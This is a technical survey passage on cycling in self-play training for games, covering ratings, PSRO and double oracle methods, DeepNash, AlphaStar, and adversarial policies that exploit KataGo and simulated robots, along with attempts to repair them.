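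### Ratings and what they leave out

Cycling is a problem only to the extent that the game itself contains cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues separate the part of a game that ratings can describe from the cyclic part. They start with a table of results between agents, in which each win for one is an equal loss for the other, and rate each agent by the average of its row. The difference between two agents' ratings is the predicted result when they meet. The cyclic part is the difference between the actual results and these predictions.

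The table below adds a beginner who loses to everyone to the three policies of rock-paper-scissors.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Beginner | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | ¼ |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ¼ |
| **Beginner** | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −¾ |

The ratings predict that rock, paper and scissors will each beat the beginner by ¼ − (−¾) = 1 point, which is exactly right. But they also predict that the three will tie with each other, which misses the whole cycle. The remainder is therefore the original rock-paper-scissors table, with zeros in the beginner's row and column. Every row of the remainder adds up to zero, so in this part of the game an agent can only gain against some opponents by losing to others.

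An agent that starts as the beginner and learns to play rock raises its rating by one point. After that, it can keep beating its previous version forever without raising its rating further. Regular matches against the original beginner would not reveal the problem, because rock, paper and scissors all win them.

Ratings also depend on which agents are in the table. With only rock and paper, the ratings would be −½ and ½. They would predict every result perfectly, and paper would look better. Adding scissors makes all three ratings zero. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that appears dominated may belong to a cycle nobody has fully observed.

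### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the games people play for enjoyment are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the amount of cycling among policies of similar skill. The bottom contains a few policies that lose to almost everything. The middle contains many different styles, each good against some opponents and bad against others. Styles matter less among the strongest players, so the shape narrows again towards the top.

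The middle can be extremely wide. Suppose two Go players each begin by placing stones in their own half of the board, in a pattern that encodes an identity number. Each then looks up both numbers in a shared table of who should win, and the designated loser resigns. The table can contain any set of results, including a single cycle through every identity, and the board has room for at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ identities, so Go contains a cycle at least that long. No sensible player would use these policies, so the proof does not show that training will run into such cycles.

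To see what more ordinary policies look like, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 agents for each of several board games. Most were search programs with different settings and random seeds, and some tried to lose. The researchers found an equilibrium among the agents, removed the agents in it as a group, and repeated the process with the rest. A large group indicates a lot of cycling. In real games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board, the groups were largest at medium skill. In Colonel Blotto, a theoretical game in which players divide resources among several battlefields, the groups kept growing as skill increased.

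Records of games between people show this shape too, which suggests that it is not just an artefact of sampling search programs. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports it in three sets of online chess games, by counting three-way cycles like rock-paper-scissors. *JiangJun* (2023) reports it in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the most cycling at intermediate skill levels.

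If the hypothesis is right, very strong agents should have less trouble with cycles. But the narrow top describes policies that researchers have sampled or that people play. A learning algorithm may find a policy that beats all of those and still has a weakness that none of them exploits. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players found such weaknesses in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and suggest that cycles may be a bigger problem for learning algorithms than for people. Even on the tiny Go board, the strongest group contained more than one style of play. The researchers propose training against a population large enough to cover the different styles.

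### Pulling towards a reference policy

Cycling can also be reduced without a population, by penalising each player for straying from a reference policy. Researchers call this regularisation. In the game xy, let the reference values be a for the first player and b for the second, and charge each player τ/2 times the square of its distance from its own reference value. The modified game has its equilibrium where

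y + τ(x − a) = 0 and x − τ(y − b) = 0.

Simultaneous steps now spiral inwards if they are small enough. If h is 0.1 and τ is ½, each step multiplies the squared distance from the modified equilibrium by (1 − hτ)² + h² = 0.9125, so after 100 steps the players have covered about 99% of the distance.

However, the players converge to the modified equilibrium instead of the true one. Solving the two equations shows that the squared distance between them is τ²/(1 + τ²) times the squared distance from the reference point to the true equilibrium. If τ is ½, this ratio is one fifth, so the players end up about 45% as far from the true equilibrium as the reference point is. A stronger pull makes learning faster and more stable but leaves a larger error. *The Harder Path* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a wider class of games. *NashDreamer* (2026) explains that exploitability never reaches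 zero with a fixed reference policy and a constant pull.

The players can remove the error by repeatedly taking the point they have reached as their new reference and starting again. Each round leaves 45% of the previous error, so after five rounds less than 2% of the original remains.

This is the idea behind Regularised Nash Dynamics, the method that Perolat and colleagues used to train DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego. It repeats three steps:

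1. Change the rewards. A player pays a charge for choosing a move more often than the reference policy does and receives a bonus for choosing it less often. The opponent's reward changes by the opposite amount, so the game remains zero-sum.
2. Train until the policies settle at the equilibrium of the modified game.
3. Make those policies the new reference.

In the example of matching pennies, both reference policies initially show heads 99.9% of the time. After one round of the method, one player shows heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Further rounds bring both closer to the equilibrium of 50%, and there is a proof that the process converges for small games like this one.

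Later work has sought better ways to update the reference policy. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compares replacing it periodically, as DeepNash does, with using a running average of recent policies. When both references have the same average age, the periodically replaced one is twice as old as the running average just before each update. The running average was better only in games where plain self-play cycled.

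### DeepNash and its successor

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A player sees where enemy pieces are but not what they are, so a predictable player is easy to exploit and good play requires bluffing. The program DeepNash learned Stratego entirely from self-play. In April 2022 it won 84% of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the online platform Gravon, and ranked third in both the yearly and the all-time tables. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs, none of which it had trained against.

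DeepMind (2022) said that DeepNash's play was "very hard for an opponent to exploit". The match results are consistent with this but do not establish it. Perolat and colleagues did not calculate exploitability, because finding a best response in Stratego is computationally infeasible. The convergence proof covers exact learning in small games, whereas DeepNash used a neural network and stopped each round after a fixed number of steps. The researchers also added rules that removed unlikely moves and obvious mistakes. Vincent de Boer, a co-author and former world champion, helped the team improve DeepNash by looking for weaknesses in successive versions.

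*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test of a later program, Ataraxos. The program played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more major Stratego titles than any other active player. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. This is better evidence of robustness than a ranking, because a skilled opponent had the time and incentive to look for a weakness. However, an automated exploiter could search for weaknesses far more extensively than a person can in 20 games.

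Ataraxos also shows that the reference doesn't have to move. When choosing moves, it is always pulled towards the same simple policy, which picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. The pull and the learning steps both shrink during training. According to *NashDreamer*, no known proof guarantees that a closely related method converges when the pull weakens in this way. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then became too predictable to keep learning and was often easy to exploit. With a good schedule, training cost a few thousand dollars, about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost.

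### More players, or shared interests

The argument that average policies approach equilibrium requires one player's gain to be the other's loss, so that a single number u describes both players' scores. In games where this isn't true, the average can be much worse than the play that produced it.

Suppose two drivers repeatedly meet at a narrow bridge. A driver who crosses alone scores 1, a driver who waits scores 0, and if both cross, they crash and score −10 each. If they take turns, each averages ½, and neither would have done better by always crossing or always waiting, so neither has any regret. Each driver's average policy is to cross half the time, but if both follow that policy independently, they crash in a quarter of their meetings and average −2.25. These average policies aren't an equilibrium, since each driver would do better by always waiting.

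In general, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed move. This guarantee is weak because, as Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out, such a pattern can consist entirely of moves that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. They also prove that cycling persists with more players, in networks where each connected pair plays a zero-sum game, provided the network has an equilibrium in which every player uses every move.

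The split into ratings and cycles also requires that the players have opposed interests and come from the same pool of agents. Balduzzi and colleagues exclude GANs because the network that makes images can't swap places with the one that judges them. Separately trained attacker and defender language models can't swap places either, so the split doesn't apply to them, but their training can still cycle when the defender forgets how to handle old attacks.

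Methods designed for two opposing players can also work well in other games. Sokota and colleagues applied the techniques behind Ataraxos to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and to dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which one player faces a team of two. Their programs set new records in Hanabi with two to five players and beat the best existing dou dizhu programs.

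## How does a population of opponents stop the cycling?

Population methods store earlier policies and keep using them as opponents so that the agent does not forget how to beat them. Bighashdel and colleagues trace part of the idea to researchers who evolved competing programs. Traits that seemed useless disappeared but turned out to matter later, so the researchers began to keep archives. An archive alone does not end the cycling, because the result also depends on how often the agent plays each stored opponent.

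### The double oracle method

McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the double oracle method in 2003 as a way to plan against an adversary. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response, and the method uses one for each player:

1. Give each player a small set of policies.
2. Work out the expected result of every pairing and write the results in a table.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium of the small game in which the players may use only the policies in the table.
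4. For each player, search the full game for a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mix.
5. Add the new policies to the table and repeat. Stop when neither player's best response earns more than the equilibrium already gives.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with only rock, the method runs as follows.

| Stored policies | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response in the full game | Exploitability |
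|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing earns more than 0 | 0 |

Simple self-play also moves from rock to paper to scissors, but then returns to rock. Double oracle keeps rock and paper in its table when it adds scissors. The table now covers the whole game, so its solution is the uniform mix, and exploitability drops from 1 to 0.

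The method cannot cycle in a finite two-player zero-sum game. At each step, either at least one player gains a new policy or both best responses are already in the table. The number of deterministic policies is finite, so the second case must eventually occur. Neither best response can then earn more than the equilibrium of the small game gives, since otherwise it would not be an equilibrium. No other policy in the full game earns more than a best response, so the players have reached an equilibrium of the full game.

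It may take a very long time, however. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even rock-paper-scissors requires every possible move. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that some games require exponentially many rounds. For one broad class of games with hidden information, this is true no matter how the algorithm chooses between equally good policies.

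### From exact solutions to deep learning

Lanctot and colleagues adapted the method to games too large for exact calculation and called it policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. Each policy is a neural network, simulated games supply the entries in the table, and reinforcement learning trains an approximate best response. The stored opponents and their weights stay fixed while the new agent trains, so it faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The final result is usually a mixture that picks one stored policy at random before each game and uses it throughout.

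PSRO also leaves open how to weight the stored policies. If the newest policy gets all the weight, the method becomes simple self-play. Equal weights give fictitious play, and weights from the equilibrium of the small game give double oracle.

Learned responses make it harder to know when to stop. Training may fail to find an improvement because none exists or because it did not search well enough. Bighashdel and colleagues therefore call the result an equilibrium only relative to the computing resources used.

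### What happens if training stops early

If a developer stops the rock-paper-scissors example after the second round, the agent always plays paper and is as exploitable as when it always played rock. The small game contains no scissors, so nothing in it penalizes the agent for relying on paper.

Exploitability can even rise as double oracle adds policies. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a game with three policies, A, B and C. B beats A by 1 point, C beats B by 2, and A ties with C. An agent that starts with A can lose at most 1 point. Double oracle then adds B, and the equilibrium of the game restricted to A and B is to play B every time, which loses 2 points to C. In a larger version with nine policies, exploitability rose in every round but the last.

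Their alternative, anytime double oracle, changes the third step. It chooses the mix of stored policies that is least exploitable by any opponent in the full game, including opponents outside the table. Suppose an agent has only rock and paper, and plays paper with probability q. An opponent earns −q on average with rock, 1 − q with paper and 2q − 1 with scissors. The largest of these is as small as possible when

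1 − q = 2q − 1,

so q is 2/3 and exploitability is 1/3. The three rounds therefore have exploitabilities of 1, 1/3 and 0, instead of 1, 1 and 0. In the game with A, B and C, the least exploitable mix after the second round is two thirds A and one third B, which loses at most 2/3 of a point.

Exploitability cannot rise under this rule, because a player who gains a new policy can still use the old mix. But the method must add a policy it does not already have. In the example, paper and scissors are equally good responses to the mix, and choosing paper again would leave the agent stuck.

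Finding the least exploitable mix requires a search through the full game, which the small table was supposed to avoid. The deep-learning version, anytime PSRO, therefore adjusts the weights of the stored policies and a single opponent in response to each other during training. This loses the exact guarantee, but exploitability still tended not to rise in experiments. In a simple game with continuous actions, ordinary PSRO needed about five million episodes to become as hard to exploit as an untrained agent, while anytime PSRO rarely became more exploitable during training. In one Leduc poker experiment, however, anytime PSRO still ended up much more exploitable than methods designed for such games.

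### Why the opponents should differ

The equilibrium of a small game often gives some stored policies no weight. If the only stored policies are rock and paper, for example, the equilibrium always plays paper, so the next agent never trains against rock. In a large game, an agent trained this way may do well against one mix of opponents and badly against all others. Lanctot and colleagues reduced this overfitting by giving every stored policy a minimum probability of appearing in training.

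Another approach is to reward the new agent for differing from the stored ones. Training then maximises

score against the opponents + λ × diversity,

where λ sets the importance of diversity. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, describe two ways of measuring it. Behavioural diversity compares what the policies do, such as the probabilities they give to each move in the same situations. Response diversity compares their results, which form rows in the table, and favours a policy that extends the range of results.

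A policy can be different without being useful. The beginner who loses to rock, paper and scissors has a row of results that no mix of those three can reproduce, but adding the beginner does not help anyone play better. Liu and colleagues prefer behavioural measures because a wider range of results need not bring a population closer to equilibrium. A wider range of behaviour may not improve the population's least exploitable mix, but it cannot make that mix worse.

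The exploitability of that best mix is called population exploitability. For the populations in the rock-paper-scissors example, it is 1, then 1/3, then 0. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated population exploitability for several versions of PSRO in Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, with 13 cards per player. The table shows their final estimates with and without a reward for behavioural diversity. Lower is better.

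| How PSRO weighted the stored opponents | Without diversity reward | With diversity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the small game | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| Equal weights | 0.230 | 0.149 |
| AlphaRank, an evolutionary ranking | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Lanctot and colleagues' rule with minimum weights | 0.366 | 0.309 |

Diversity clearly helped with equal weights. With equilibrium weights and AlphaRank, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The rule meant to prevent overfitting did worst in both columns, so broader practice is not always better when training time is limited.

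### AlphaStar's league

The best-known population trained to play the video game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described the program, AlphaStar, in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The agents first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a league, where they had three different roles:

- **Main agents** were the ones that the team wanted to make strong. They trained against themselves and against saved copies of agents from the whole league.
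- **Main exploiters** looked for weaknesses in the main agents. They did not have to be good against anyone else.
- **League exploiters** trained against saved copies from the whole league, to find strategies that no agent in it could handle well.

The team regularly saved copies of the agents and often reset exploiters to their starting point so that they would look for new weaknesses. This was another way to obtain diversity, and it did not require rewarding exploiters for being unusual, since an unusual strategy was useful to them only if it won.

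AlphaStar's matchmaking favoured opponents that were hard for the learner. One version of the rule chose each opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − w)², where w was the learner's probability of beating that opponent. An opponent it beat half the time had a weight of 0.25, and one it beat 90% of the time had a weight of 0.01, so the harder opponent appeared 25 times as often. Under equal weights, the learner would have spent many games on opponents it had long since mastered. If it began to lose to one of them again, that opponent's weight went up.

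The team also trained agents with parts of the league missing. Agents trained by ordinary self-play had high ratings but were worse at beating their own earlier versions than agents that also trained against past opponents. Adding the exploiters raised the main agents' ratings. These results support the explanation that a population reduces forgetting, and they show that a high rating can hide forgetting.

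AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league on the game's official server, with all three of StarCraft's playable races, and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. To do this, it had to cope with many human styles. But it played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents could not easily study it and prepare, and the ranking is weak evidence of how it would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The proof for double oracle also does not apply to AlphaStar's training league, because the league's matchmaking does not solve a small game and its responses are only approximate.

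### Finding better opponents at lower cost

PSRO is expensive partly because every new policy has to play the stored ones. If each of N players has M policies after a round, that round adds

Mᴺ − (M − 1)ᴺ

entries to the table. With two players and ten policies each, this is only 19. With four players it is 3,439, and Liu and colleagues calculate that 1,000 games per entry would require about 3.4 million games. They put the cost of training one new response at only about 10,000.

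Their method avoids these extra games by using the results of training games, even though the new agent was still improving when it played them. It also limits the number of stored policies and removes one from the weakest group when it reaches the limit. Ordinary PSRO took 1.81 times as long as this method in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. Their method also performed better in both.

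Deleting policies can bring the cycling back. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player can store only two moves and always deletes the oldest. When it holds rock and paper, it plays paper, then adds scissors and deletes rock. It then plays scissors, adds rock and deletes paper. This cycle continues forever, with an exploitability of 1. Liu and colleagues, who don't delete by age, found that too low a limit on stored policies lost important ones and too high a limit spread training too thinly. A limit of 30 worked well in their games.

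Another way to save time is to fill in only part of the table. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) tests a method that fills in up to 5% of the entries each time it builds the table and estimates the rest. After 12 rounds on artificial 21-by-21 games, exploitability was 0.024, compared with 0.113 when entries were chosen uniformly at random under the same limit.

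Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the number of policies needed. They prove that if a rule weights the stored policies using only their results against each other, there is always some game in which it either fails to reach an equilibrium or has to add every policy. In some of these games, a rule with information about the full game could finish in a few rounds. Their own method, Global PSRO, obtains some of that information by testing policies before keeping them:

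1. Choose several different mixes of the stored policies and train a response to each.
2. Add each response provisionally and estimate the population exploitability that would result.
3. Keep the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent that the estimation procedure trained against the resulting population.

After each method had trained for 153.6 million steps of play in 13-card Goofspiel, Global PSRO had an estimated population exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.193 for ordinary PSRO, 0.191 for anytime PSRO and 0.132 for the best of the other methods. Global PSRO had already reached 0.160 after a quarter of the training. In smaller games, choosing at random among the candidate responses made the results much worse, which suggests that testing the candidates matters as well as having a variety of them.

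The Goofspiel figures come from a more thorough version of the procedure that Global PSRO uses to choose its policies, so an error shared by the two versions could make Global PSRO look better than it is. But Global PSRO also did better in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, which are small enough to evaluate exactly. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game, ordinary PSRO did slightly better.

*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) gives each new policy the weight it would have earned if it had been in the population from the start. An earlier method, online double oracle, resets all the weights to be equal when a policy is added, which discards what the players have learned. The new policy's weight can be calculated without replaying old games, because a policy's total past score is the number of rounds multiplied by its expected score against the opponent's average policy.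 If two existing policies have weights of 2 and 1 and the new policy gets a weight of 3, the new probabilities are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

In small games with exact best responses, this often reduced exploitability. With imperfect responses, which are normal in deep learning, it did worse than equal weights in two of the three main test games. Giving past results less influence fixed the problem, but Wang and colleagues chose how much to reduce that influence for each game after seeing the results.

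### Are populations worth the cost?

Most of these studies compare one population method with another. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such methods do better than well-tuned ordinary self-play. It compared PSRO and three other specialised methods with three policy gradient methods, which adjust a network directly to make successful moves more likely. One of these was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method in single-agent reinforcement learning.

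The five test games were a form of Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. All have millions of distinct decision situations, but Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates exploitability exactly. Their results therefore don't depend on whether a trained exploiter found a weakness.

For each of the 35 combinations of method and game, they tried 50 groups of settings with three random seeds, training for ten million steps each time. They then reran the best five groups with ten new seeds, so that a lucky run would not decide the result. The 7,000 runs took more than 345,000 hours of processor time in total.

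None of the four specialised methods outperformed the policy gradient methods. PSRO was "largely noncompetitive". It did poorly in three of the games and in direct matches. In one version of Hex, it found an equilibrium with some random seeds but not others.

All three policy gradient methods limited the size of each update and discouraged the agent from becoming too predictable, which is a form of regularisation. The results therefore don't show that self-play works without protection against cycling. The best settings for the regularisation were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries use 0.01 or less by default, so earlier studies may have dismissed these methods after testing them with unsuitable settings. The practical choice is between two remedies for cycling, and regularisation took less computation here because it doesn't require training a series of best responses.

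The comparison has limits, most of which Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only the original PSRO, although dozens of later versions exist, and four of the five games were similar to each other. Stopping at ten million steps may favour methods that improve quickly, since PSRO divides its training among many policies. PSRO's best responses came from DQN, an older learning method, so some of the gap may reflect the quality of those responses rather than the use of a population. The researchers had predicted the outcome, and one of them, Sokota, had helped develop one of the winning methods. They published their code and all the runs so that others could check the tuning.

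Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, removed one of these objections by training PSRO's best responses with PPO. PSRO still lost to their method, a regularised policy gradient, by an average of 0.153 points per game in Liar's Dice, 0.149 in two-player poker and 0.092 in Battleship. However, they used 25 rounds of training in these games, whereas Liu and colleagues note that PSRO studies often use more than 100 even in Leduc poker. A longer comparison might narrow the gap, but would take more compute.

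Better tuning may also widen the gap. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports policy gradient baselines that outperform those of Rudolph and colleagues, though it does not report how much further tuning would help PSRO.

Populations may still have an advantage when good play requires mixing many distinct strategies. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) compares methods on games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions. In one, the Glicksberg–Gross game, PSRO came closer to equilibrium than the regularised policy gradient. PSRO added a strategy to its mix every round, so it eventually used more strategies than the other method.

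## Are agents trained by self-play hard to beat?

An agent trained by self-play can beat almost every opponent it normally meets and still lose most of its games to a much weaker player trained specifically against it. Researchers call such a player an adversarial policy. Its games help researchers estimate the agent's exploitability and identify the weakness. The best-studied cases come from Go, where self-play has produced programs far stronger than any person. Researchers have since tried several ways to fix these programs' weaknesses.

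### Robots that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that another team had trained by self-play. The robots had trained for at least 680 million time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, so they had some protection against cycling. Gleave and colleagues froze each robot and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps.

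In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The blocker trained by self-play won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time while lying contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. The runner could have won easily by ignoring its opponent. When the researchers replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position, the runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, although it did worse than before against the ordinary blocker. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

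The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling, where a player who falls over loses. One adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and in 88% of games its opponent fell over trying to tackle it. But against two other wrestlers, the adversaries won less often than ordinary opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the adversarial blocker, which cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against the ordinary blocker, while a second runner, trained against both, kept most of it. But when the researchers repeated the attack, new adversaries beat both runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. The new adversaries used a different method, lying down where the runner would trip over them.

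These robots were not very good at their games, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with more skill. Researchers could test this in Go.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns much as AlphaZero does. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses the network to explore possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 128 or more visits.

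They trained the adversary as follows:

1. Freeze KataGo and start the adversary with random weights.
2. Let the two play each other, and train only on the adversary's moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
3. When the adversary searches ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In ordinary self-play, a program assumes that its opponent would play as it would.
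4. Begin with an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the adversary wins often enough, switch to a later version, and finally let KataGo search more.

The attacker has to be able to run KataGo's network on any position but does not need to see its weights.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones elsewhere, and KataGo passed when its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. But under the rules in use, KataGo earned no points for areas that still contained the adversary's stray stones. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

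Some people objected that a human might also pass in such a position, because human players agree to remove hopeless stones before they count. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had lost under rules it had trained on, with its features for human-style scoring switched off. The trick also stopped working when KataGo searched even a little. The researchers then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing early and repeated the attack, and the second adversary found a much more serious weakness.

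### The ring

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. If the opponent occupies every empty point next to a group, the whole group comes off the board.

The adversary starts by placing a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's stones form a closed ring around the group, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which usually has few empty points left and no way to escape, but it plays elsewhere. Its network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before it loses the ring, often only one move before. The ring is usually so large that its capture decides the game.

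The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. A version from about halfway through training already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

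More search helps KataGo avoid losing moves, but not in every position. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing mistake at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But it chose a losing move in all five positions taken from games it had lost at one million visits, even when given a billion.

The adversary is itself a weak player, ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server. An amateur can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats any amateur who does not know the adversary's strategy. This cycle shows that a very strong program can still lose to a weak opponent unlike the players Czarnecki and colleagues sampled, though it doesn't refute their spinning-top hypothesis.

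Without any retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. After studying the adversary's games, Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help against the strongest program available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the same strategy to beat several more programs. The weakness is therefore common to many Go programs, even though the adversary's exact moves work well only against KataGo.

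### Repairing KataGo with examples

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, set two goals for a repaired Go program. It should not make mistakes that a person could easily correct, and nobody should be able to train, with little compute, an adversary that reliably beats it. They tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each, and none of the defences met either goal.

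From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions in which a ring was forming, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. This defence reduced the original adversary's win rate to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the repaired program and brought its win rate back up to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence had taken. The new strategy was a slight variation on the old one.

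They also found an attack that didn't use a ring. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. After the adversary captures them, KataGo needs to take one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier whole-board position, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

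In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack no longer won any games at 512 visits, and the win rate of a recent ring attack had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which made a larger, longer ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

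For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. When its results stopped improving, the researchers froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it again.

After nine rounds of adversarial training, the final KataGo was still superhuman but slightly weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the undefended version when both used 4,096 visits. With enough search, it lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. But the last adversary, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

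Tseng and colleagues also tested the final KataGo against an attacker that had not followed the whole contest. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had discovered the ring, and trained it directly against the final KataGo. It also discovered a ring attack, with a more complicated shape, and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. This training took less than 5% as much computation as the defended program's training.

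### Forgetting and incomplete coverage

A defender can lose to an attack because it has forgotten how to withstand it, or because it never learned how, since nothing like the attack came up in training. Researchers can test for forgetting by replaying the old adversaries, but they have to train a new one to test for incomplete coverage.

The runner that practised only against the fallen blocker forgot how to play normally. KataGo's failure after nine rounds was different, because each new version, with at least 16 visits, could usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest one. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which still included games from every earlier round. They had not planned this, but it had much the same effect as the archives of old opponents that population methods use.

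The adversaries' results are also evidence against ordinary cycling, because the last adversary in the series could beat every version of KataGo. The weakness it exploited had probably been there from the start, rather than being an old one that the defence had reopened.

KataGo lacked a general way to respond to a ring. The adversaries kept finding new variants, mostly by changing the group inside. This group was very large in the second round, small in the middle rounds, and usually a small diamond in the final one. To a person, these are all the same trap, and capturing the group inside defeats them all. KataGo learned to handle each variant, but this helped it much less with the next one.

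Storing old opponents can therefore prevent forgetting, as it did here, but it doesn't expose the agent to attacks that nobody has found yet. The double oracle method's guarantee depends on adding best responses until no new ones are left, and Go has far too many policies for nine rounds to come close to that.

### Is self-play itself the cause?

Wu had suggested that the network's design was at fault. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board by combining information from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn a local rule for determining whether a group is safe, and that rule might fail for a large ring.

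Tseng and colleagues tested this with their third defence, a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it from scratch by self-play until it reached the level of top professionals, and it won two of three games against professionals. At 65,536 visits, where they estimate it is superhuman, it lost 78% of its games to an adversary they had retrained against it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. It was vulnerable on 13-by-13 boards too, where opposite sides are closer together and a shortage of layers should matter less.

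Convolutional networks were apparently not the cause, so Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining one. A program that always plays an equally strong opponent that reasons exactly as it does may have little reason to explore strange positions. It could settle on a way of judging groups that works in all its own games but fails for rings. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and showed no sign of going away with more self-play, which fits this explanation.

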